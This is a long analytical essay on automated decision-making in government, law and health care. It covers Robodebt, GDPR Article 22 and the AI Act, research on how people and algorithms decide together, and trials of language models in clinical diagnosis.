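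Ordinary working arrangements can spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels it. The programmer Nolan, in *No Dehumanising Tech*, observes that companies judge engineers on whether their code works, managers are far from the people affected, and front-line staff find it easiest to follow the software. She gives the example of a risk tool used by American immigration officers, which their agency changed in 2017 so that it always recommended detention. Officers could override it, but few did, and detentions rose steeply. The officers and the tool's programmers could each hold the other responsible.

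The main reply to all this is that designers and managers remain answerable. A dog owner is responsible for a bite even if he couldn't predict whom the dog would bite. Likewise, if managers know that 1 in 20 of a model's fraud warnings is wrong and send every warning to debt collectors unchecked, they are responsible for the harm, even though they couldn't predict which families would suffer it. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina similarly blames people's poor judgement about what the machine could do, rather than the machine itself.

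This reply deals with most of the gap in hospitals, courts and welfare offices, because these institutions can test a system, watch its results and switch it off. It doesn't cover the case in which managers tested the system carefully and it still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, but the same is true when a careful doctor makes an honest mistake. The institution can still correct the decision and pay compensation.

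It is harder to hold people answerable in practice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people over Robodebt and announced its findings in March 2026, eleven years after the Cabinet committee approved the scheme. It found that one official had corruptly misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and another had corruptly misled the Ombudsman. Neither finding was about designing the formula. The commission cleared the other four people and referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

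### Signs that an institution has lost control

The cases above suggest several warning signs:

- **Staff can't correct an obvious mistake.** Robodebt officers reportedly couldn't use evidence that the department already had.
- **A review leads back to the same system.** An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes Australian programmes in which a reviewer can only order the system to decide again, whatever rights of appeal the law appears to give.
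- **Defeats don't change the rule.** The department lost in the tribunal case by case and kept averaging.
- **Staff almost never override the software**, or one change to it alters thousands of outcomes overnight. An insurer whose doctors approve nearly every proposed denial should worry about this too.
- **Managers count cases closed and money saved, but not errors.** Robodebt's managers reported record savings to the minister and left out their staff's concerns.
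- **The leaders who approved the system don't know how it works.** Cabinet ministers approved Robodebt from a document that didn't mention averaging.
- **People must do the fact-finding that the institution used to do**, such as looking for five-year-old payslips.

Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. For example, staff may rarely override a system because it is rarely wrong. The institution can test this by asking experienced staff to decide 200 randomly chosen cases from the original evidence, without seeing the system's results. If they agree with the system in all 200, the true rate of disagreement is probably below about 1.5 per cent.

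Someone must also have the authority to stop the system if the results are bad, since the Australian department went ahead despite its comparison in 2014. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the government consider giving an outside body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended publishing the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and consulting front-line staff while a programme is being designed. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, reports that the government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle. But the law professor Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms, while protecting individual rights better than before, do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

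## Reasons, appeals and the legal right to a human decision

Anyone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know why the institution made it. A reason consists of a fact about the case and a rule that makes that fact relevant. A score combines many facts into one number, and the person who receives it can't tell which facts mattered.

### One refusal, written two ways

Suppose a housing association in an EU country turns down a woman's application for a subsidised flat. It could write, "Your application scored 41 points. Applicants need 50." Or it could write, "You owed your last landlord €1,900 in 2025. We refuse people who have owed more than a month's rent in the past two years, unless they have kept to a repayment plan for six months."

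If she knows the reason, she can correct a factual error, perhaps by finding the bank transfer that her landlord credited to another tenant. She can dispute the rule, for instance because she lawfully withheld rent while the heating was broken. Or she can accept the refusal, start a repayment plan and apply again in six months. If she knows only the score, she can't tell which of these to try.

A housing association that scores applicants with points can still give reasons. Suppose everyone starts with 70 points, and one applicant is refused a flat with 41 because she lost 15 for arrears, 8 for moving house often and 6 for being new in her job. Without the arrears she would have had 56 points and got the flat. She would also have passed, with 55, if she had moved less and kept her old job, though neither change would have been enough alone. Both explanations are true, but the one about arrears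 is more useful to her because she can do something about them. Explanations that describe what would have changed the result are called counterfactual. They show her how to pass but not why arrears should lose her 15 points, so she can't dispute that rule until the association defends it.

The stated reason must also be the one that produced the result. A language model can write a plausible letter for any refusal, and officials sometimes think of a respectable reason after they have decided. If a housing association's software refuses an applicant and the stated reason is arrears, the association can remove the arrears from her file and run the program again. If the program still refuses her, the arrears don't explain the refusal. The association can't run the same test on an official, who would remember the original file.

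### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Separate EU rules cover the police and criminal courts.

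The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap. Under guidance that Huq discusses, the article does not apply if a person meaningfully reviews the decision and considers other factors. The GDPR doesn't explain how to judge the quality of that review, and Huq asks whether the reviewer must reconsider the merits or only check that the procedure was followed. A reviewer who checked only the procedure would find that the housing association had added up the woman's points correctly, while one who reconsidered the merits would ask about the heating.

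The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA wouldn't reveal how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get a proper explanation from either company, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Huq notes that a German court had excluded credit scoring from the equivalent right under the directive that preceded the GDPR. After SCHUFA, a housing association that buys scores and refuses almost everyone below 50 can't safely rely on an employee's signature to avoid the rules on automated decisions.

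*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the GDPR's right of access entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. A complex formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. Neither a score of 41 on its own nor a page of source code would be a sufficient explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

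### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU had not adopted the proposed change to Article 22 by December 2026, so the original text still applies. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) describes the change as turning a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

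The proposal would also loosen the contract exception. At present, someone can argue that an automated decision isn't "necessary" for a contract if an employee could have made it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, would reject that argument in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read a law. Under the draft, organisations should also use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. However, the governments seem to have resisted the Commission's restructuring of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council text had apparently dropped it.

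The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Parliament should settle its own in February, and the two sides can negotiate only after that.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act also covers systems that only assist a human decision-maker if they count as high-risk, as many used in hiring, credit and public benefits do. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people affected by a significant decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

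These duties would help most where Article 22 is weakest, when a person signs a decision that largely came from a machine. But the part of the Omnibus that amends the AI Act did become law, in July 2026. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

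### Britain and the United States

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with rules close to the Commission's proposal. Organisations may make most kinds of significant decision without meaningful human involvement, as long as they tell the people affected about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

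The United States has no general equivalent. Its best-known ruling on the issue is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin judge's use of his COMPAS score at sentencing. He objected that he couldn't examine the secret formula and that the score rested on data about groups. His expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge, reasoning that the data about him were public or came from Loomis himself, so he could deny or explain them. But it ruled that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits.

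This let Loomis correct errors in his criminal record or his questionnaire answers, but not argue that COMPAS gave one of them too much weight. The limit on judges is also hard to enforce, because a judge can say that other factors would have led to the same sentence, and an appeal court can rarely prove otherwise.

### Huq's four possible grounds

Legislators have said little about why people should have a right to a human decision. Huq considers four possible grounds and finds that none justifies the right in general.

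A right to a human decision would protect people from mistakes if human decisions were more accurate. American courts, however, judge accuracy by how a procedure performs across many cases and don't promise each person a correct result. By that standard, Huq thinks machines will often do better on tasks that both people and machines can perform. Later trial evidence is less favourable to machines than he expected, because Dane County's judge made fewer needless bail orders than the PSA alone would have. Accuracy can therefore be a good reason to keep a particular judge instead of a particular tool, but that reason no longer holds if a better tool becomes available.

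People may also lose the chance to take part when a machine decides their case. Huq distinguishes the value of participating for its own sake from the value of giving reasons, which might be new facts or a request for an exception. Both are important, but neither requires a person to make the first decision. The housing association could let software sort the applications and have an employee listen to everyone facing refusal. Having a person decide doesn't guarantee a hearing either. The Utah judges, for example, set bail from a file.

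A third ground is that the state owes it to people to treat them as individuals and give reasons for its decisions. Huq argues that opacity doesn't distinguish machines from people, because nobody can look inside a judge's mind either. But a judge has to state reasons that an appeal court can examine, and an institution that uses a model should have to do the same.

The last ground is harm to society as a whole, particularly through shifts in power. Automation can make it cheap for an agency to pursue far more people than its staff could, as happened with Robodebt. Requiring a person to decide every case would slow the agency down, but a limit on the number of cases or an independent audit would address the problem more directly.

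Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. This right would include due process, privacy and equality as well as scores that match how often the outcome occurs. Institutions also shouldn't use machines where there is no good measure to predict, or where the decision requires a moral judgement.

These exclusions are broad. Most institutional decisions involve weighing harms or applying a norm as well as making a forecast, so a strict reading of Huq's second exclusion would leave people in charge of much of bail and sentencing. His right also can't replace an appeal. Suppose a model gives the woman a 20 per cent chance of paying her rent, and it is well calibrated, so 20 per cent of applicants with that score do pay. She may still have been refused because of a bank transfer in the wrong account, and she needs somebody to check the transfer.

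### An emerging human right

In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), the international lawyer Yuval Shany argues that the right to a human decision is well on its way to becoming a human right. That status would make it universal and inalienable, and would require states to protect people from violations by companies. A French law of 1978 restricted automated profiling in certain decisions, and Shany finds later versions of the right in American state consumer laws, China's 2021 data protection law and an African Union convention that came into force in 2023. The arguments for the right, including fears of arbitrary power and the loss of participation and dignity, resemble those for established human rights.

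This is good evidence that governments increasingly recognise such a right, though Shany acknowledges that they disagree about what it includes. Some laws ban certain automated decisions, others let people opt out, and others offer an appeal. A ban would give the woman a human decision from the start, while an appeal would give her one only if she asked. The spread of the right doesn't answer Huq's argument, because countries may copy one another's laws without a good justification. Huq also says that the French law and the directive that followed had little practical effect.

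In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the philosopher John Tasioulas argues that people rightly care about how an institution reaches a decision as well as whether it is correct. Accuracy may matter most in a cancer diagnosis, but someone facing a criminal sentence also has reason to want a judge who can take responsibility for the decision and who judges them as a fellow citizen.

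Tasioulas and Huq can both be right. Huq was looking for a general justification for a right to a human decision, and a justification that works for sentencing need not extend to every loan and parking permit. I think a legislature should therefore list the decisions that a person must make, such as imprisonment, and guarantee a good explanation and appeal for the rest. Article 22 instead applies one test to every decision with a significant effect and then allows wide exceptions.

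### Before, after and above the loop

In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), the law professor Jeremias Adam-Prassl examines the reasons given for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to protect human agency instead, by involving people before, after and above the loop as well as in it. He and several colleagues had used these terms in a 2023 proposal for regulating software that manages workers. Under that proposal, employers would consult workers before introducing a system, workers could ask a person to review its decisions afterwards, and impact assessments would provide oversight from above.

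Before the loop, the housing association could ask tenants whether arrears should count at all, and how many points to deduct for them. After the loop, the woman could show a reviewer her bank transfer. Above the loop, a regulator could compare refusals across thousands of applicants and suspend the system if it found a pattern of mistakes. Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, mentions British proposals for an algorithm ombudsman, who could hear complaints about automated decisions in fields from credit to health care.

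The proposal puts people where they can do the most good. An employee who approves one application at a time can't change the 15 points and may not catch mistakes in the file. But "failed on all counts" seems too harsh, because the SCHUFA ruling made a credit agency answerable under Article 22 for scores it had presented only as information. In criminal sentencing, consultation beforehand and review afterwards are poor substitutes for a judge who listens to the defendant before deciding.

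### What a working appeal needs

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost the chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. An appeal should ensure that someone looks into a disputed result, so that finding a mistake doesn't depend on luck.

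An appeal needs enough time for the person to collect evidence and for the reviewer to read it. A reviewer with 40 appeals in a seven-hour day has about ten minutes for each. The institution should also delay the effects of the decision where it can, because winning an appeal is little use to a housing applicant if the housing association has already given the flat to somebody else.

She also needs to know which facts the association used, where it got them, and which rule it applied. The reviewer needs the original evidence as well as the system's summary, or they will probably repeat its mistakes.

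The reviewer must have the power to change the result, not just to send the application back to the same program. If the rule itself is wrong, the reviewer should be able to report it to someone who must change it or explain why not, so the next applicant doesn't have to make the same appeal.

Finally, the institution should record how often appeals succeed and compare that with how often it makes mistakes. The table shows two invented housing offices where every successful appeal corrected a real mistake.

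| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 2,000 |
| Successful appeals | 80 | 400 |
| Success rate on appeal | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong refusals in total | 500 | 500 |
| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 16% | 80% |

Office A leaves 420 people wrongly refused, compared with 100 at Office B, although it looks more generous because it grants four appeals in five. Neither office can work out the last two rows from its appeals alone. Experienced staff would have to re-examine a random sample of unchallenged refusals. Office A should then find out why so few people appeal, starting with whether its letters give a reason or only a score.

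## Having a person and an algorithm decide together

Most institutions that adopt a model also keep a person to review its advice, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. Supporters expect the person and the model to catch each other's mistakes and so do better together than either would alone.

A person and an algorithm can together make better decisions than either alone only if the person can tell which is right when they disagree. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claims to decide. A caseworker working alone gets 75 per cent of them right, a model gets 80 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both get 600 claims right and 50 wrong. Only the caseworker is right on another 150, and only the model on the remaining 200. A caseworker who always knew which answer was right when the two differed would decide 950 claims correctly. One who tossed a coin over each disagreement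 would get about 775 right, fewer than the model's 800.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets in which people made yes-or-no judgements with and without an AI's advice. When the advice contradicted their own judgement, people adopted it only 34 per cent of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. A caseworker with these habits would get 788 claims right, compared with 750 if she decided alone and 800 if the model did. She would override the model 252 times and be right in 120 of those cases, slightly fewer than the half she would need to match the model's accuracy.

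### What 106 experiments found

The same pattern appears in a much larger body of research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The table gives the differences in performance in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Difference | 95% interval |
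|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If an institution only compares staff who use an algorithm with staff who don't, it will usually see an improvement, but it may miss that the algorithm would have done better alone.

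Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate the last two rows with a study in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate at both of two tasks. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews only 55 per cent of the time. With the AI's help they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. People working alone classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, and with the AI they reached 90 per cent, which was better than either alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when advice about it is wrong. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference on average.

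The experiments behind these averages had very different results, and many of the participants were online workers rather than professionals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also points out that most of the experiments used simple systems from before today's leading language models. Stronger models probably make the problem worse, because they outperform the reviewer on more tasks, and adding a reviewer tended to reduce accuracy on such tasks.

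A more hopeful reading is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people got this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the pair scored 0.30 above the better of the person and the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, the pair scored 0.31 below. The gain could be due to chance, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Courts and welfare offices mostly resemble the experiments without feedback, since officials learn outcomes months later or, for people in jail, not at all.

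### Deferring too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had to respond to events that appeared on reliable gauges, and some also had a computer that usually prompted them. When the computer failed to prompt them, these students responded to 59 per cent of events, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. The students with the computer had stopped checking the gauges carefully.

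*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes omission errors, in which a person fails to act when the machine gives no alert, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that time pressure and complex tasks make automation bias worse, while having to answer for one's decisions reduces it.

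Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm when one would accept the same advice from a person. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well MBA students had done, based on their applications, and paid them for accuracy. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some of them wrong. They were then less willing to let their pay depend on the model than people who hadn't seen its forecasts, even if they had seen it beat their own. Later research found that people accept an imperfect model more readily if they can adjust its forecasts.

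An institution can't detect either tendency from the override rate alone, because an official who overrides one recommendation in ten may be overriding the wrong ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

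Many laws let governments use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that if people can't do that job, the condition makes officials and the public less worried about the algorithm without correcting anything. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm, before relying on them as a safeguard. His demand for evidence seems right even if oversight sometimes works. Whether staff can oversee a tool depends on what information they have that the tool lacks, and the best field evidence on this comes from child protection.

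### Deciding which families to investigate

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will go into foster care is high enough, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it. For a time, a technical fault filled some of the tool's inputs with zeros, so workers saw incorrect scores.

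De-Arteaga and her co-authors used the fault to test whether workers noticed wrong scores. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of the calls that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked mandatory by mistake. Workers did not ignore the tool, though, and after it was introduced they investigated 71 per cent of the calls that the correct scores would have marked as mandatory, up from 58 per cent.

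This is good evidence that the workers did not defer blindly to the tool, but the fault produced errors that were unusually easy to catch. The workers had listened to the call and could open the same records, which still had the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. If a model draws the wrong conclusion from correct data, the records won't show a mismatch, and a worker trained with the tool from the first day might not look for one.

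Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the same tool's effect on racial disparities. The county later sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
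| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers kept the tool from widening the racial gap, though they hardly narrowed the existing one. Part of the difference may also come from the threshold, because relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races. The accuracy result reversed when the data were corrected. In the original data, the tool alone was right 51.0 per cent of the time and the workers using it 46.5 per cent, but in the corrected data the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 per cent. The researchers no longer think their data show which is more accurate.

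Neither study could show whether children were safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five workers discussed each report. For a random half of families, they could also see a score for the risk that the child would go into foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard.

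Children whose teams had the score later made fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. A combined index of such visits fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and admissions involving an injury fell by 21 per cent. The teams got better at choosing which families to investigate, while investigating no more families than before and no more of those with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than the children whom teams without the score decided not to investigate. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score prompted workers to discuss who had custody and what had changed since earlier reports. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases.

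The statistical evidence is modest. If the score had no effect, a fall in the index this large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time, and a fall in injuries this large about 7 per cent. New reports to the agency and removals into care didn't change detectably. Grimon and Mills also estimate, using a simulation, that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have done. They could not test this directly because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide. Still, the trial shows how a person and an algorithm can do better together than the meta-analysis would suggest. The tool handled the long history while people dealt with the call, and nobody had to guess whether a recommendation was wrong, because the score came without one.

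### Two scores for the same applicant

A selective American university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on its past decisions. For each of 19,545 applications in 2022, Lee and her co-authors calculated two scores, using models of similar accuracy trained on data from slightly different years, and randomly chose which one the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

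So the officers didn't simply follow the score, as people with severe automation bias would have done. But only about 4 per cent of the applicants in dispute got in, and the data can't rule out an effect of one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Officers may have weighed the score sensibly against essays and references, or they may have paid it little attention. Lee and colleagues can't tell which, and they warn that the result doesn't show that the officers were correcting the model's mistakes.

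### Four designs for a joint decision

Showing officials the algorithm's advice first is quickest and lets them spend their time on cases where the score and the file seem to conflict. But the advice can become the starting point for their own view, and the institution never finds out what they would have decided without it. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge made about as many mistakes with the score as without it.

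Officials can record a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's advice. This protects their independent view, but it takes extra time, and people tend to stick to what they have already decided even when the advice is right.

In a third design, which Berger and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. Nobody has to judge the AI's advice, so the second person needs to be good at the task but not at spotting the AI's mistakes.

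In the benefits office, the caseworker and the model agree on 650 claims and are right about 600 of them. A second caseworker, also right 75 per cent of the time, decides the other 350.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | 750 |
| Caseworker reviews the model's advice | 788 |
| Model alone | 800 |
| Second caseworker settles disagreements, mistakes unrelated | about 863 |
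| Second caseworker settles disagreements, mistakes overlap as in the ten datasets | about 813 |

The last row is more realistic, because hard cases tend to mislead everyone. In the datasets, the second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right, but 53 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Most of the advantage disappears, although the design still performs better than the model alone.

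The design also did better than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. One dataset concerned predictions of re-arrest, though members of the public made them. The researchers recombined answers that people had already given, so they didn't test how a second person would behave if they knew a case was disputed. The advantage also depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77 per cent of these cases. When the AI was wrong, the design did about 12 percentage points worse than giving people its advice. Between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed a second person, so an office with few experienced staff might reserve them for that role.

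An institution can choose a different rule if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose half of the 1,000 claims are valid, and the caseworker and the model err independently, at their usual rates, on both valid and invalid claims. The model alone would wrongly refuse 100 people and wrongly pay 100. If the office refused a claim only when the caseworker and the model both rejected it, it would wrongly refuse 25 people and wrongly pay 200. If the office considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful payment, it should prefer this rule, even though it produces more mistakes in total.

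In the fourth design, the model decides some cases and people decide the rest. Canada's visa system does this when it approves simple applications and leaves every refusal to an officer. The reanalysis of New York bail decisions also supported giving the algorithm only those decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on. The institution has to know beforehand which cases the model handles badly, but a model can assign high confidence to its decision on a case unlike any in its training data. A random sample of the cases it decides alone should therefore still go to a person.

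### How reviewers change with practice

The results of a short trial may not hold six months later, because the way reviewers use an algorithm can change with experience. Some people come to trust a tool too much, others stop paying attention to its warnings, and others learn when to rely on it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials accounted for such changes. They propose trials in which some staff have the tool throughout, some never have it, some get it later, and some lose it partway through.

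Suppose the benefits office does this from January and compares the groups in June:

| Caseworkers in June | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the model | 75% |
| Are using it for the first time | 82% |
| Have used it since January | 78% |
| Had it since January and have just lost it | 71% |

The model helps newcomers by 7 points, but habit has reduced that gain to 3 points for regular users. Caseworkers who have lost the model do 4 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests they have lost some skill. A trial that compared only regular users with caseworkers who never had the model would show a gain of 3 points and miss both problems. Randomising case by case, as in Dane County, can also hide them, because using the tool may affect how the same person decides cases without it.

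### What to log

To learn whether a reviewer adds anything, an institution needs records that most case-management systems don't keep:

- the reviewer's own decision, made before seeing the advice, at least in a random sample of cases
- the model's recommendation in every case, including those where the system hides it from the reviewer
- the final decision, the time the reviewer spent, and the reason for any override
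- what later happened, or the verdict of an experienced colleague who re-examines the evidence without seeing either answer.

The colleague should check cases in which the reviewer and the model agreed as well as those in which they didn't, or mistakes they share will go unnoticed. The institution can then compare the reviewer alone, the model alone and the final decisions on the same cases. It can also calculate how often the reviewer gives up their own judgement for the model's advice when that advice is right, and how often they do so when it is wrong. If the two rates are about equal, the reviewer can't tell good advice from bad, and a different design would use their time better.

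Measuring these rates takes many cases when the model is good, since a model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time makes only about 20 mistakes in 400 cases. An office can measure them sooner by adding invented files that contain deliberately wrong recommendations to the reviewer's work, provided that staff know it does this and no real person's claim is delayed.

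## Health: diagnosis, treatment and coverage

A woman who arrives at hospital short of breath may need three decisions: a doctor diagnoses her, she and the doctor choose a treatment, and an insurer decides whether to pay for it. Diagnosis is mostly a question of fact, and a later scan or operation often shows whether it was right. The choice of treatment also depends on how she weighs the possible outcomes, and coverage depends on the terms of her policy. Better predictions therefore help most with diagnosis and least with coverage.

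### Diagnosing from a written case

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing where they came from. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

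That last figure comes from only three attempts at each case, using a prompt the researchers had carefully refined. GPT-4 also did not have to do a large part of a doctor's job, because someone had already questioned and examined the patient and written down what mattered. Still, the physicians had access to a model that diagnosed the cases better than they did, and using it barely improved their performance.

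Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* to test whether a different way of working would help. They instructed a GPT-4 system to analyse each case itself, set its diagnoses beside the clinician's, and criticise both. Clinicians who answered first averaged 75 per cent before consulting the AI and 82 per cent afterwards, though a second look at the case may explain some of that gain. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85 per cent. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from either group's average with AI.

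In the same trial, when the AI received the clinician's answer along with the case, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with only 3 per cent when the AI analysed the case first. A doctor learns little from the AI's agreement if it was given her answer, so a hospital should run the model before showing it the doctor's view, even if the doctor sees the result later.

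Newer systems have done well on harder cases. In a *Science* study summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested a system called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disorder. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for junior specialists and 23 per cent for doctors still in training. The one senior specialist in the study scored 66 per cent, but with so few cases the difference from PULSE could be due to chance.

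Five junior specialists then reconsidered their diagnoses after reading PULSE's. When they had been wrong and PULSE's diagnosis was different, they switched to the right answer 35 to 47 per cent of the time. PULSE's diagnoses also led them to abandon some correct answers. The evidence suggests that the machine is better than most doctors at naming the disease in a complete written case, but it doesn't show that adding a doctor improves the answer.

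### Deciding what to do next

A doctor who has the right diagnosis can still forget a test or choose a dangerous drug. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI advice on such decisions, using 100 questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Across 24 AI systems, following the advice as given would have risked severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing.

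More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. A reviewer will find these hard to catch because everything on the screen may be correct.

Wu and colleagues also gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each, some with access to GPT-5.4. The physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it, but scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Some never used GPT-5.4. Those who did averaged fewer than two exchanges per case and often left out its good advice. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own or GPT-5.4's, because each included recommendations the other lacked.

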